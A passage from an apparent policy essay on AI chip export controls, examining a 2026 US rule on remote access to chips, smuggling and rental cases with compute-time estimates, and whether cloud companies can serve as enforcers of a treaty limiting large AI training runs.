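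Its rival Z.AI is a less clear case. It did not release its GLM-5.5 model in November as planned, but one source attributed the delay partly to American companies' defenses against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). The new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI did release a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three times as large. If such progress continues, developers will be able to make up for some of the lost chips.

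Even doubling the interval would only delay a developer. A six-month delay may matter a great deal to a country trying to stay ahead of a rival, but it isn't enough for a treaty that forbids a dangerous model, unless inspectors can use the extra months to find the developer.

The suppliers also reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues say that some data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. The Business Times reported that by November 24 the hourly price of a B300 had fallen 7 percent to $7.19, and that Asian data centers were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price drop is consistent with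 a sudden loss of Chinese demand, but one month's change could have other causes.

The table gives estimates of what the computing power in these cases could do if someone gathered it at one site. The estimates are based on assumed prices of $25,000 per chip in the Texas case and $400,000 per eight chips for the Supermicro servers. The chips in both cases are counted as H100s, although some were newer.

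| Case | Approximate H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, chips exported | 130 | 7 months | 6 years |
| Most a Chinese company can rent without a license | 760 | 38 days | 1 year |
| Moonshot's abandoned deal | 5,000 | 6 days | 2 months |
| Texas, exported or attempted | 6,400 | 5 days | 45 days |
| Supermicro servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 | 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

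The last three could each have broken the two strictest proposed bans within about two months. None could have reached the loosest limit, 10^27 FLOP, in under eight years. Smuggling and renting on this scale would therefore threaten a strict treaty much more than a permissive one, though an evader might combine several such sources.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

The November rule gives data centers a role that Lennart Heim and colleagues had already proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argued that companies renting out computing power could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. These companies would verify who their customers are and what they are doing, keep records that regulators can use, protect models from theft and cut off customers who break the rules.

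The US Commerce Department had proposed part of this in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a very large model. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal a year later. The 2026 rule takes a different approach, because it attaches the duty to the chips, so it also binds foreign cloud companies that use American technology. In its announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presented this as bringing the rules for remote access into line with those for physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI.)

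Cloud companies can do this more easily than the upstream providers that carried McColo. Hurricane Electric, one of those providers, said it could not legally read McColo's traffic. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and can see whether they are all working at full power on one job. It can therefore notice, without reading the customer's data, that someone has kept 5,000 chips busy for two months.

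A company that rents out AI chips can also check customers more thoroughly. Seriously investigating the customer behind a $79-a-month server, like the one Alrwais and colleagues rented under a false name, would have cost more than the sale was worth. On a $150 million contract, the company can afford to trace the customer's owners. It also has more to lose, since its chips may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars and it will probably want to buy newer ones.

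But a customer that large is also hard to give up. McColo was one of many customers for its upstream providers, whereas the operator of a data center built for a single Chinese tenant may be unable to repay its loans without that tenant, and so would have a strong reason to accept a front company's explanation. The cloud company may also be complicit, as officials suspect Megaspeed was in diverting chips. A treaty could not rely on a company's records if the company was part of the scheme.

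Outsiders can still act against such a company through the buildings it uses. On November 24, one day after the United States listed the seven firms, Malaysia's trade ministry said that every data center operator in the country would be advised not to host, lease space to or serve them (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). This resembles disconnecting a bulletproof host, but losing a building would also stop a training run. Malaysia wants to keep its data center industry, which needs American chips, and it had just learned that countries that tolerate evasion could lose access to them.

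A government that wanted the forbidden model could instead own the cloud company, keep its records secret and guarantee its income. Russia's protection similarly lets local data centers ignore Western sanctions. How much the threat of future export restrictions mattered would then depend on how soon the company needed new chips. If it already had enough chips and spares, it could finish the training run long before a ban on new deliveries had any effect.
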